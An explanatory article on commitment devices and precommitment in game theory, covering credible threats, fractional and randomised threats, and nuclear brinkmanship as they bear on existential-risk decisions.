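# Precommitment and commitment devices for existential-risk decisions

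## What is a commitment device, and why use one against catastrophe?

A commitment device is an arrangement by which a person, a company or a government removes some of its own later options, or attaches a penalty to departing from a plan. A saver who locks money away until retirement uses one, and so does a general who burns the bridge behind the army. Binding oneself in advance like this is called precommitment. Economists began to analyse it in the mid-1950s, and it soon became central to thinking about nuclear war. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Precommitment matters here because many plans for avoiding such an outcome depend on somebody later doing something they will by then have strong reasons not to do, such as launching a retaliatory strike or halting a profitable project that has turned dangerous.

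### A threat that nobody has reason to carry out

An aggressor and its neighbour, the defender, play a game with two moves. The aggressor first either seizes a piece of the defender's territory or leaves it alone. If the aggressor seizes it, the defender either gives way or retaliates, and retaliation starts a war that ruins both. The payoffs are invented.

| What happens | Aggressor | Defender |
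|---|---|---|
| Aggressor leaves the territory alone | 0 | 0 |
| Aggressor seizes it, defender gives way | +10 | −10 |
| Aggressor seizes it, defender retaliates | −100 | −100 |

The defender announces that it will retaliate, but working backwards from the last move shows that the threat isn't credible. Once the territory is gone, the defender gets −10 if it gives way and −100 if it retaliates, so it gives way. The aggressor can predict this, so it attacks, because attacking gets it +10 and holding back gets it 0.

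The threat is still part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others'. If the aggressor expects retaliation, it does best to stay at home, and if it stays at home, the defender never has to carry out the threat. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) that a Nash equilibrium requires good choices only along the path the players actually follow. It can therefore include an empty threat that is never tested. In 1965 the game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter requirement, subgame perfection, under which the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every later part of the game that could be played as a game of its own. The part that begins after the seizure is such a subgame, and retaliating is the wrong choice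 in it, so the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is the one in which the aggressor seizes and the defender does not retaliate.

If the defender instead acts first and makes retaliation unavoidable, the aggressor compares 0 with −100 and does not attack, so the defender ends with 0 instead of −10. The defender gains by having fewer options, which is counterintuitive. Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) contrasts this with the ordinary case, in which people sensibly prefer more money, more choice of occupation and earlier rewards.

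Commitment can also help when players act simultaneously. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, works through a crisis in which two sides decide at the same time whether to escalate. If both do, each loses 5; if only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1; if neither does, nothing changes. In the equilibrium he thinks most plausible, each side escalates with probability one fifth and has an expected payoff of −0.2. A side that first visibly destroys its own ability to back down gets 1, because the opponent would then lose 5 by escalating but only 1 by backing down.

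A commitment is credible if others believe it. An actor bluffs if it declares a commitment it does not intend to carry out, and reneges if it abandons a commitment when the time comes, whether or not the commitment was sincere. In the territory game, the aggressor does not need to work out whether the defender is bluffing, because even a sincere defender will still face a choice between −10 and −100.

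### Threats and promises

Some statements that sound like threats need no commitment device. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) set aside cases such as a firm warning that it will cut its price if a competitor does. If the cut would be profitable anyway, the firm is only informing the competitor of its incentives. The difficult threats are those that the maker has no incentive to carry out, either before the event or after it.

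Promises run into the same difficulty. As Slantchev puts it, a threat burdens its maker when it fails, while a promise does so when it succeeds. Suppose a government offers North Korea aid in return for dismantling its nuclear programme. If the offer fails, the government owes nothing. If it works, the government owes the aid but has nothing more to gain by providing it, because the programme is already gone.

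This is why Schelling counted the "right" to be sued among a corporation's useful privileges. A firm that no one could sue would struggle to borrow. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to release a prisoner but needs a guarantee that the prisoner will stay silent afterwards. Both want this bargain but may be unable to make it, because the prisoner may have no way to guarantee silence.

The beneficiary of a promise wants it kept and will press for that. But once a threat has failed to change the target's behavior, both its maker and its target would prefer to forget it, so the maker has to be bound to a third party or a mechanism that will ensure the threat is carried out.

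### Two reasons to bind oneself

The defender's plan is time-inconsistent, which means it is best today but will no longer be the best choice when the time comes to act. Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, found the same pattern in a single person with no opponent.

Suppose someone gives full weight to a reward available now, a weight of 0.5 to one a year away and 0.4 to one two years away. Offered 10 next year or 15 the year after, this person prefers to wait for the 15, since 15 × 0.4 is 6 and 10 × 0.5 is only 5. A year later, the 10 is immediate and counts in full, while the 15 is still a year away and counts as 7.5, so the person takes the 10. The preference has reversed even though the rewards are the same and the person has learned nothing new. Strotz proved that, in his model, plans are safe from this kind of reversal only if each further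 year of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor below 1. With a factor of 0.8, the 15 counts for more than the 10 both today (9.6 against 8) and next year (12 against 10), so the person waits both times.

A person who sees the reversal coming can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for changing course later. Strotz did this himself by taking his academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, even though he lost interest by doing so. He opened his article with the passage of the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast, so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *“Eyes Open” Self Control* credits Elster with recognising Ulysses' situation as the archetype of such choices.

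Krzysztof Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who gives the order or the one who later begs for release. In the poem the answer is easy because everyone knows what the song does. It is harder for a government that has committed to shutting down a dangerous laboratory at the first sign of trouble, if its scientists then report that the sign came from a faulty sensor. The government may be tempted to back out, or it may know more than it did, and the commitment binds it either way. Strotz thought uncertainty was the main reason people do not precommit more often, since they will also give something up to keep their options open. His alternative was to abandon the ideal plan and choose the best plan that one will actually follow. The defender would then assume that it will not retaliate, and spend the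 money on fortifications. Chrisoula Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, considers a third possibility, that an agent capable of simple resoluteness may not need the device.

Schelling instead wanted to change what other people expect. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay $16,000. Insisting on $16,000 achieves little if the seller knows the buyer would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea as a graduate student from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, not the book itself.

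*Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) calls the two purposes non-strategic and strategic precommitment. Ulysses' ropes would work even if nobody outside the ship knew about them, but the buyer's bet gives up freedom for nothing unless the seller knows about it. A convincing bluff would also work for the buyer, but it would do nothing for Ulysses. Decisions about catastrophe often involve both purposes. A state that pledges to stop a dangerous programme may distrust its own successors and also want its rivals to slow down, and an arrangement that meets one need can easily fail to meet the other.

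### Five ways of binding

The devices that recur in nuclear strategy, in AI development and in ordinary politics come down to five methods.

- Remove an option. Hernán Cortés beached his ships in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat.
- Attach a penalty. The house buyer remains free to pay $17,000, but the bet makes it ruinous.
- Hand the decision to someone or something else. A president can leave the approval of treaties to a more hawkish legislature, and a government can leave retaliation to a machine.
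- Let chance decide. The actor binds itself to a lottery with known odds, so that a threatened punishment may carry a probability well below one.
- Make the commitment depend on others. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, American states pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national vote, but only once enough other states have done the same.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) describes removal as "hard" commitment and penalties as "soft". It also uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to show why conditional commitments deserve separate treatment. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An unconditional vow to cooperate doesn't help, because the other player will exploit it. A binding vow to cooperate if and only if the other player does removes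 the chance of exploitation and gives the other player a reason to cooperate. However, conditional commitments are usually much harder to construct, and something else on the list generally has to enforce them.

These methods can fail. In Schelling's example, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. A contractual penalty may bind nobody if everyone with a stake can be brought into the negotiation.

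### What changes when the stakes are existential

The threat of a penalty may do little to keep a company to its promise to stop a project that might kill everyone. If the company breaks the promise and the project goes badly enough, no court, customer or voter will be left to punish it. If the project goes well, the company can point to its success, and the public may be forgiving. The penalty is therefore weakest in the two cases the company will be thinking about. The best available remedy is to penalize an earlier act. Schelling noted that a workable threat may have to attach to visible acts that do no harm in themselves, such as carrying a weapon instead of using it. For a dangerous project, that could mean a penalty for building the facility or skipping an inspection, while people are still alive to impose it.

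Reputation, the most common support for threats and promises in ordinary life, is also scarce. *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists* (Gul 1997) explains that repeated dealings make threats and promises credible that would not be credible in a single encounter. But Slantchev writes that this requires players to care enough about the future, to expect to deal with one another for a long time, and to have reputations that carry over from one area to others, conditions he calls difficult to achieve even in everyday diplomacy. A decision that might end all future dealings fails the second condition. No state can build a record of keeping its word in such decisions, and a record of firmness in trade disputes is weak evidence of what it would do in a nuclear war.

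Parties can try to create repetition by dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that each side risks little at a time. Schelling recommended this, and it does help, but cooperation tends to unravel backward from the last step. In Slantchev's example, Israel hands over land piece by piece while the Palestinians give up armed activity in return, and completing the exchange is worth 5 to each side. At the last step, though, Israel gets 6 by stopping and only 5 by finishing. Foreseeing that, the Palestinians stop one step earlier, for 4 instead of 3. By the same reasoning at every earlier step, Israel never makes the first concession, and the two sides are left with 1 and 0. Slantchev expects real negotiators to complete a few steps, because neither is sure of the other's incentives, and then to falter as the end approaches. Completing the early steps helps little if survival depends on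 the final one, such as giving up the last warheads.

The greater the potential loss, the smaller the chance of error a commitment device can be allowed. In the territory game, if automatic retaliation deters an attack that would otherwise be certain, it saves the defender 10. If the mechanism goes off by accident with probability *q*, the expected loss is 100*q*, so the device is worth having as long as *q* is below one in ten. If the loss from war is ten million instead of 100, the tolerable chance of error falls to one in a million. Slantchev points out that no warning system can be perfect, since one sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to something innocent, like a stray satellite falling into the atmosphere. When the stakes are smaller, people can correct a bad commitment after it misfires, but after a catastrophic misfire they may not get the chance.

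Finally, the threatened act can be the catastrophe that the device was meant to prevent. Schelling argued that, for deterrence, no threat is too large unless its size makes it hard to believe, because a threat large enough to succeed never has to be carried out. This argument is sound if success is certain. If there is even a small chance that the threat will fail, through an accident or because the opponent misreads it, then its size matters, and so does the number of bystanders it would harm. A promise is safer because keeping it only requires its maker to give up some advantage, and nobody dies. Larger threats can also be less credible, since an opponent may reasonably doubt that anyone would destroy the world over a patch of territory. A defender therefore has two reasons, safety and credibility, to make a smaller threat. One option is to threaten a stated chance of the punishment instead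 of the punishment itself.

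## How does a randomised commitment work?

In the territory game, the defender can deter an attack without threatening certain war. Suppose it binds itself to retaliate with probability 0.1 and to give way otherwise. An aggressor that attacks then has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 100. Its average payoff is −1, so it does not attack. Any probability of retaliation above 1/11 has the same effect. A threat to carry out a punishment with a stated probability below one is called a fractional threat.

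The classic treatment is chapter 7 of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which first circulated in June 1959 as a RAND Corporation paper titled *Randomization of threats and promises*. Game theorists at the time were mostly interested in randomisation as a way to be unpredictable. In a game of pure conflict, a player flips a coin so that the opponent cannot guess the next move. Schelling wanted the opponent to know the true odds, because the opponent is supposed to respond to them.

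Schelling drew on another familiar use of lotteries, to divide things that cannot be cut up. A country that needs only some of its young men for a long period of service can draw lots instead of taking all of them for a short one. Similarly, someone whose only available favour is too generous can promise a chance of it. Scaling down a promise has an obvious benefit, because the person who makes it has to deliver any excess. For threats, Schelling imagines a man who has a grenade, wishes he had tear gas, and could threaten a small chance of setting the grenade off. Since a successful threat is never carried out, he has a reason to scale it down only if something might go wrong.

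### The two limits on the odds

Schelling's game has two players, Row and Column. Column moves first and either complies or defies. Row then either refrains or punishes. Each cell gives Row's payoff first and Column's second, and *X* and *Y* are positive numbers.

| | Column complies (I) | Column defies (II) |
|---|---|---|
| Row refrains (i) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row punishes (ii) | 0, 0 | −*Y*, −*X* |

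If Row makes no threat, Column defies, knowing that Row will then prefer 0 to −*Y*. If Row can bind itself beforehand to punish defiance, Column complies and Row gets 1. Each player's best outcome is scored as 1 and its second-best as 0, so *X* and *Y* measure how bad the punishment is for each player relative to what that player has at stake in the dispute.

Let *P* be the probability that Column defies whatever Row threatens. Column might do so because Row misjudged what Column wants or failed to get the message across, or because Column had bound itself to defy before the message arrived or is unable to comply. Row chooses π, the probability that it will punish defiance.

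Column gets 0 by complying. By defying it gets 1 with probability 1 − π and −*X* with probability π, which averages 1 − π − π*X*. This is below 0 only if

π > 1/(1 + *X*).

Row's threat, if it is above this limit, succeeds with probability 1 − *P* and brings in 1. With probability *P* it fails, and Row then loses *Y* with probability π. Row's average is therefore 1 − *P* − *P*π*Y*. Making no threat gives Row 0, so the threat is worth making only if

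π < (1 − *P*)/(*PY*).

Row's average falls steadily as π rises, so Row should choose the lowest odds that still deter.

If *X* = 4, *Y* = 20 and *P* = 0.1, the lower limit on π is 1/5, or 0.2, and the upper limit is 0.9/2, or 0.45. A threat of certain punishment is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 to Row, so Row would do better to let Column have its way. With π just above 0.2, the threat is worth about 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The whole improvement comes from the one case in ten in which the threat fails, when Row's average loss is about 4 instead of 20.

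With these payoffs, a threat of certain punishment is worth making only if *P*, the chance of failure, is below 1/21, or about 5%. A fractional threat, which makes punishment a lottery, remains worthwhile until *P* reaches 20%. If Row thinks *P* is between these values, a fractional threat is the only kind worth making.

Schelling notes that a smaller punishment would work as well as a less likely one. If the punishment is a fine or a number of lashes, π can stand for the fraction of the maximum that Row will certainly inflict. But he adds that cutting the probability reduces both sides' expected losses in the same proportion, while cutting the punishment may not. With catastrophes, a certain loss of 1% of a population and a 1% chance of losing everybody also differ, because a society can recover from the first, even though the expected number of deaths is the same. Anyone who cares about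 recovery will therefore set *Y* much higher for extinction than the number of deaths alone would suggest.

Column also has only one way to offend in this game. In *Optimal Threats*, Brams and Kilgour (1987) let each side choose how far to encroach on the other. They found that, in some cases, the best threats are more than proportionate against small encroachments and less than proportionate against large ones.

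### When the punishment is a catastrophe

The next table keeps *P* at 0.1 and makes the punishment much worse, first for Row alone and then for both players.

| *X* | *Y* | π must exceed | π must stay below | Value to Row at the lowest odds that deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.009 | −19.1 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.8 |

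If only *Y* rises, no probability of punishment works, because Column still needs a one-in-five chance of punishment before it complies and Row cannot accept even one in a hundred. Once *X* rises to 200 as well, some probabilities work again. Both losses are now fifty times their original size, and Row can compensate by making the punishment about a fortieth as likely.

So Row can scale down a punishment only if *P*/(1 − *P*) is smaller than (1 + *X*)/*Y*, because otherwise no workable odds exist. Apart from *P*, this depends on how the two sides' losses compare, each measured against what that side hopes to gain, and not on the absolute size of the punishment. Two governments may dread extinction equally and still have very different values of *X* and *Y*. A ruler who expects to be overthrown and shot if he backs down may regard nuclear war as only a few times worse than backing down. For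 the country threatening him, war may be a thousand times worse than giving way. *X* and *Y* will also differ if Row counts the deaths of bystanders worldwide and Column counts only its own dead.

Someone who regards extinction as infinitely bad can't use a fractional threat of it, because the upper limit is then zero for any *P* above zero. Even with finite losses, the room for error is small. In the third line of the table, the usable range runs from about 0.5% to 0.9%. Probably no one could estimate the risk of war created by a troop movement or a blockade that precisely, so a threat inside this range would need something close to an actual lottery machine.

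### Punishment by accident

Threatened harm can also happen when it should not. In Schelling's example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe this until the car speeds up, and once it does, they may crash before the hitchhiker has time to understand and obey. The driver is in danger for at least that long too, so the risk must be one he can tolerate. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to skid off the road at sixty, his threat would not work, because he would never have a reason to reach sixty.

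Suppose that the chance of an accident is proportional to the odds of deliberate punishment, so that it equals απ. (A watchdog that is quicker to bite intruders is also quicker to bite innocent passers-by.) Leaving *P* aside for the moment, Row gets 1 with probability 1 − απ and loses *Y* with probability απ. The threat is worth making only if

π < 1/(α(1 + *Y*)),

while the lower limit stays at 1/(1 + *X*). With *X* = 4, *Y* = 20 and α = 0.1, the upper limit is about 0.48. A threat at 0.2 has a 2% chance of going off by accident and is worth 0.58. If α is above 5/21, or about 0.24, no odds satisfy both limits.

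Schelling treats the two dangers separately, but a threat that is worth making when only one is counted may not be when both are. With *P* and α both at 0.1, the threat at 0.2 is worth only 0.98 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.09, and the usable range shrinks from 0.2–0.45 to roughly 0.2–0.22. In the catastrophic version, with *X* = 200 and *Y* = 1,000, there is no usable range, because even at the lowest probability that deters, the threat is worth about −0.1.

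### Commitment with no condition attached

So far, Row has drawn lots only after Column defies it. Row could instead make an unconditional randomised commitment, binding itself to a lottery that takes place whatever Column does. This case needs separate treatment because Row may punish Column even if Column has complied.

In the same game, a firm commitment to punish makes Column comply but leaves Row with 0 in the lower left cell, and a firm commitment to refrain encourages Column to defy. Row does better by committing to a coin flip between punishing and refraining. Column then gets 0 by complying and an average of (1 − *X*)/2 by defying, so it complies as long as *X* is above 1, and Row gets an average of 0.5. If *X* is 4, Row can lower the probability of punishing to just above 0.2 and get an average of almost 0.8.

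This works because Row loses only the reward when it punishes a compliant Column. If Row lost 1 in the lower left cell instead, only odds below one half would be worth having, and if it lost *X* or more, none would. An unconditional lottery is therefore useless when the punishment is a disaster for Row whether or not Column has complied. It suits milder acts, such as inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes an inspector who commits to using a "roulette wheel" with verifiable odds to choose whether to inspect in each period. Once the odds of inspection reach a critical level, the inspected party complies. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) lists security systems deployed for Los Angeles airport, air marshals and the US Coast Guard, in which a defender commits to odds that an attacker can observe.

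Schelling's second example is a different game, in which Column will cooperate only if it has some chance of a reward.

| | Column chooses I | Column chooses II |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses i | 2, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Row chooses ii | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Row prefers ii whatever Column does, so without a commitment, Column expects ii and chooses II, and Row gets 2. Committing to ii changes nothing. If Row commits to i, Column chooses I, but Row still gets 2. Threatening to answer II with i doesn't help either, because Column would still expect ii after choosing I. Column would then get 0 from choosing I and 1 from choosing II, and so would choose II.

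Row can instead commit to ii with probability π and to i otherwise. Column averages 4(1 − π) from I and 1 + π from II, so it chooses I as long as π is below 0.6. Row then averages 2 + π, which is 2.5 for a coin flip and approaches 2.6 as π nears 0.6, where Column still averages 1.6. Schelling calls this a combination of a fractional threat and a fractional promise, because Row threatens a fairly high chance of i if Column chooses II and promises the same chance of i if Column chooses I.

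Row gains still more if it can make the odds depend on Column's choice. It can then answer II with i for certain, which gives Column a payoff of only 1. If Column chooses I, Row can play ii with any probability below 0.75, since Column will still average more than 1. Row's payoff rises to almost 2.75.

For a randomised commitment to work, the opponent must know the odds before choosing an action, but not the result of the draw. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, works through a game in which a player gets 2 by committing to a single action and almost 2.5 by committing to a nearly even mixture of two. If the player draws first and then commits to whichever action comes up, the gain from mixing disappears, because the opponent sees that action and replies to it.

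### Misjudged opponents

All these limits depend on Row knowing its opponent well. Schelling called the assumption that *P* does not depend on π somewhat special. It fits a population in which some burglars steal for money and respond to the odds of prison, while the rest steal for fun and ignore them. If burglars instead vary by degrees in how easily they are deterred, better odds of catching them will deter more of them, and the lowest odds that deter a typical burglar are no longer the best choice.

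The difference can be large. Suppose *Y* is still 20 and one opponent in ten still ignores every threat, but the others have tipping points spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.3 instead of all at 0.2. A threat at 0.2 now deters only 45% of opponents and is worth −1.75. Row's best threat is at 0.3 and is worth 0.3. Row's uncertainty has raised the best odds by half and cut the benefit by two fifths.

*Brinkmanship*, a chapter of the textbook *Games of Strategy*, applies the two limits to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, using illustrative payoffs. An American threat makes moderate Soviet leaders withdraw only if it carries more than a 60% chance of war. How much risk the United States can accept depends on how likely it is that the Soviet leaders are hard-liners who will never withdraw. President Kennedy put the chance that the blockade would lead to war between one in three and even, and the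 textbook treats this as his estimate of the chance of facing hard-liners. At one in three, the United States can accept a risk of up to 75%, so a threat that carries between 60% and 75% is worth making. At even odds it can accept only 37.5%, which is too low to make moderates withdraw. The result also depends on the Soviet payoffs. If withdrawal is worth −5 to moderate leaders instead of −4, the minimum risk rises to 70%, and a threat set at 65% to leave a margin above the original minimum fails.

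Some of this fragility comes from choosing the best odds, which lie next to the point where the opponent is indifferent between replies. A small error can therefore lead the opponent to choose the reply that is worse for the committing player. Bulinski and colleagues proved that this is normal when one player commits first. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is either a single action, which is stable, or a genuine mixture to which the opponent has a second, equally good reply that leaves the committing player worse off.

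The obvious remedy is to keep some distance from that point. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) considers opponents who infer the odds from a limited number of observations. In its simulated security games, commitments with a safety margin did much better on average than the textbook optimum, even when the opponent had seen a very large number of draws. In Schelling's game with *X* = 4 and *Y* = 20, raising π from 0.2 to 0.25 lowers Row's expected payoff by only 0.1 and is enough for an opponent for whom *X* is only 3. But with *X* = 200 and *Y* = 1,000, Row cannot double the minimum odds without passing the upper limit.

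### After the draw

Suppose Column defies and the random draw selects punishment. Row must then choose between −20 and 0, exactly as if it had threatened punishment for certain. Low odds reduce Row's expected loss from making the threat, but they don't make the punishment easier to carry out once it is due, and Row will be tempted to ignore the result or draw again. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) explain in *We haven't got but one more day* that the threatener has to give up control of the outcome in advance while keeping control of its probability.

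*Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) finds the same dependence on commitment in a courtroom. A prosecutor designs an investigation to persuade a judge, who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and 30% of defendants are guilty. A fully informative investigation convicts only those 30%. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates all the guilty and a random three in seven of the innocent. Half of the people it incriminates are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, and the conviction rate is 60%. But a prosecutor who could choose case by case would incriminate everybody, and the judge would ignore the investigation. In this setting the prosecutor gains from commitment exactly when the best investigation involves randomisation.

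Cheating on a lottery is also hard to detect. Everyone can see when Row backs down from a threat of certain punishment, but if Row threatens a one-in-five chance of punishment and draws in private, it can refrain whatever the result and say that the draw did not call for punishment. An observer would have to see 14 acts of defiance go unpunished before the probability of such a run under honest draws fell below 5%. For a threat carried out with probability 0.005, the number is about 600, which is more tests than anyone will be able to make of a threat of extinction.

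*Reputation for Playing Mixed Actions* (2020) shows that a patient player can, under some conditions, gain the benefit of being known for choosing actions with particular probabilities. Building this reputation takes a more elaborate strategy than building one for a single fixed action. It also takes a long series of encounters with opponents who can see what the player did. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) examines cases in which opponents cannot tell some actions apart. A mixture of two such actions is not credible if the player always prefers one of them, because opponents cannot detect a switch to it.

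Secrecy does less harm where a contract is enforceable. In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026), an adviser publicly commits to a lottery over payment schemes and sees the result in private before giving advice. This works because the adviser is bound to whichever scheme is drawn. No court can hold a state threatening war to the result of a draw, so its opponent would need proof that the draw was fair and some reason to think the state could not stop what followed. In his next chapter, Schelling avoids this problem by replacing the lottery with a risk that neither side fully controls, such as a limited war growing into a general one, so that nobody has to decide whether to obey the result.

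## Can a risk that nobody fully controls make a threat believable?

"I may retaliate" is usually a weaker threat than "I will" because it admits that the threatener can still decide, and the opponent can then predict the choice. In the territory game, a defender that "may" retaliate still has to choose between payoffs of −10 and −100 once the territory is gone. Schelling began chapter 8 of *The Strategy of Conflict* with this point and then described an exception, the threat that "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure". If war could start through an accident, a subordinate's mistake or a government's confusion, the opponent can predict little from the threatener's preferences.

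Brinkmanship means pressuring an opponent by raising a shared risk that neither side fully controls. Schelling pictured the brink as a slope that gets steeper, where a climber may slip despite trying hard not to, dragging down anyone on the same rope. At the edge of a cliff, by contrast, the climber can decide whether to jump, so a threat to jump convinces nobody.

### Where the risk comes from

The risk can arise without anybody issuing a threat. In a crisis, both sides put their forces on alert, partly because each fears that the other will strike first, and false alarms and hasty decisions become more dangerous. A Soviet leader in 1960 might have been sure that Washington would never choose to start a nuclear war over a small seizure of territory, and still have hesitated to cause a month-long crisis like that.

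Schelling interpreted limited war in the same way. It inflicts losses, but it also raises the chance of general war, so a force too small to win can still deter. A threat that creates only a chance of general war is also less dangerous to carry out if it fails to deter. If a 1-in-20 chance does not stop the enemy, the threatener can go through with it and still have a 19-in-20 chance of avoiding general war.

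Announcing such a risk does not create it. A government that said it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today would impress nobody. In one of Schelling's examples, a man in a boat tells his companion to row or he will tip the boat over and drown them both. The companion doesn't believe him. But if the man starts rocking the boat, the companion has a reason to row, because the boat might tip over whether or not anyone wants it to.

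His purest version of the tactic is a box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day with odds that the enemy knows, and if the wrong number comes up, the box sets off a total war. It runs until the enemy complies, and its owner cannot stop it. At 1% a day, the chance of war would reach 26% within thirty days. This is still a lottery with stated odds, but the box acts on the result automatically, so nobody has to choose to carry out the threat.

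In a real crisis, nobody knows the odds of catastrophe. They are a matter of judgement, both sides' actions change them, and no outsider can check them. A government that is moving ships and troops around cannot keep the odds within the narrow range that a catastrophic threat can require. Brinkmanship makes a threat credible because the threatener no longer has to choose deliberately to carry out the punishment, but the threatener also no longer knows how large a risk it has created.

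### How much risk each side will run

*Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) gives the standard formal account. In its model, the longer a crisis lasts, the more likely it is to have gone out of control, and each side decides only when to quit. A side gains *w* if the other quits, loses *s* if it quits itself, and loses *d* if disaster comes before either side quits.

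Suppose a side could be sure of winning if it ran a total risk of *r*. It would average *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr*, and it would accept as long as this was no worse than −*s*. Powell calls the largest acceptable risk the side's resolve:

*R* = (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*).

In the territory game, the aggressor has *w* = 10, *s* = 0 and *d* = 100, so its resolve is 10/110, or about 9.1%, the same 1/11 that a fractional threat had to exceed. The defender has *w* = 0, *s* = 10 and *d* = 100, so its resolve is 10%. If both sides know this, the aggressor knows the defender will hold out longer. It would run some risk in a crisis and gain nothing, so it never starts one. The defender's plain threat was empty, but its willingness to run a risk of up to 10% protects it. But this margin is small, so if the territory were worth 12 to the aggressor, the aggressor's resolve would be 10.7% and the defender would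 give way at once.

The formula implies that brinkmanship favours whichever side minds the catastrophe less, relative to what it has at stake. When the disaster is existential, this puts a defender at a disadvantage if it counts the deaths of bystanders around the world. If counting them raises its *d* from 100 to 10,000, its resolve falls to 0.1%, and an aggressor that counts only its own losses wins without a fight.

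In the model, there are no crises if everyone knows which side is more resolute. Crises arise when each side thinks the other will probably give way first. With each day that passes without a concession, each side has more reason to think its opponent is tougher than expected, until one decides that its chance of winning no longer justifies the extra risk. Powell compares this to an unusual auction in which the bids are amounts of risk and every bidder runs the second-highest risk bid. If one side would accept a risk of up to 8% and the other up to 3%, both run a risk of 3%.

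The sides usually stop well short of their resolve, because holding out longer improves the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. In one of Powell's illustrations, a state with a resolve of 10% runs a risk of only about 1.5% when its opponent's resolve has an even chance of being below 10%. He also finds that a state can push harder if its opponent believes it is tough, which gives every state a reason to look tougher than it is.

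Safer equipment might not reduce the total risk of a crisis. Powell cites a result by the economist Barry Nalebuff that, in this kind of model, the total risk does not depend on how quickly a crisis becomes dangerous, because both sides quit sooner when the danger grows faster. By the same reasoning, better safeguards would lead them to hold out longer, provided they knew about the safeguards and cared only about the risk.

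This version of the model leaves out governments' choice of how hard to fight. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, Powell (2015) added a trade-off between military power and risk, and found that a challenger uses less power the more likely the defender is to be the more resolute side. Schram's (2025) result in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* is less reassuring. He assumes that evenly matched armies fight for longer and that longer wars offer more opportunities for a nuclear accident. With illustrative numbers in his formula, a war between equals has a 4.8% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange, compared with 1.8% for a war that one side is 90% likely to win. An attacker may therefore reduce the nuclear risk by using overwhelming force, which Schram suggests partly explains how the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956. The risk can also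 make a defender less willing to fight, and its threat therefore less believable.

A state could instead apply pressure while trying to limit the risk of escalation. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that the threat of a limited conventional success can coerce a nuclear-armed rival if the challenger has an option that would succeed militarily without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect.

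Limited retaliation is another alternative, in which a state destroys one target and threatens to destroy another the next day. Schelling mentions "taking out" a Soviet city every day until Soviet troops leave a country they have invaded. The harm is certain but bounded, a leader orders each strike, and the pressure comes from the threat of the next one. Brinkmanship may cause no harm at all, but if things go wrong, both sides may lose everything. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a limited nuclear strike would also raise the risk of total war. But limited retaliation does not depend on anyone losing control, which became important once critics asked how rational leaders could lose control.

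### Who makes the last choice?

A collision between two aircraft or a false radar warning does not start a nuclear war unless somebody then orders a launch. The political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott centre their critique on the fact that threats that leave something to chance do not take human decisions out of a crisis. A leader who receives news of an accident faces the same kind of choice as the defender in the territory game. If launching means suicide, a rational leader will not launch, however long the crisis has lasted. The opponent can predict this, so the risk should be zero and should put no pressure on anyone. Pauly and McDermott replace the image of a slope with a series of ledges, where a climber who falls may be injured but can still decide whether to go further down.

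Powell himself had made a similar argument in 1985. According to Pauly and McDermott, he said that when both sides have forces that can survive a first strike, escalation from limited to total war requires an irrational act. If that act is implausible, nothing has been left to chance, and limited retaliation is the better model. In his later model, he assumes that the risk rises with time.

In Pauly and McDermott's account, a person still chooses whether to carry out the threat, but that choice may not be rational. People under attack may want revenge more than survival. People may also panic or mistake a false alarm for a real attack, and subordinates with access to weapons may act without orders. The opponent gives way for fear of an irrational choice, since neither side can be sure how the other's leader, or its own, will behave in that state.

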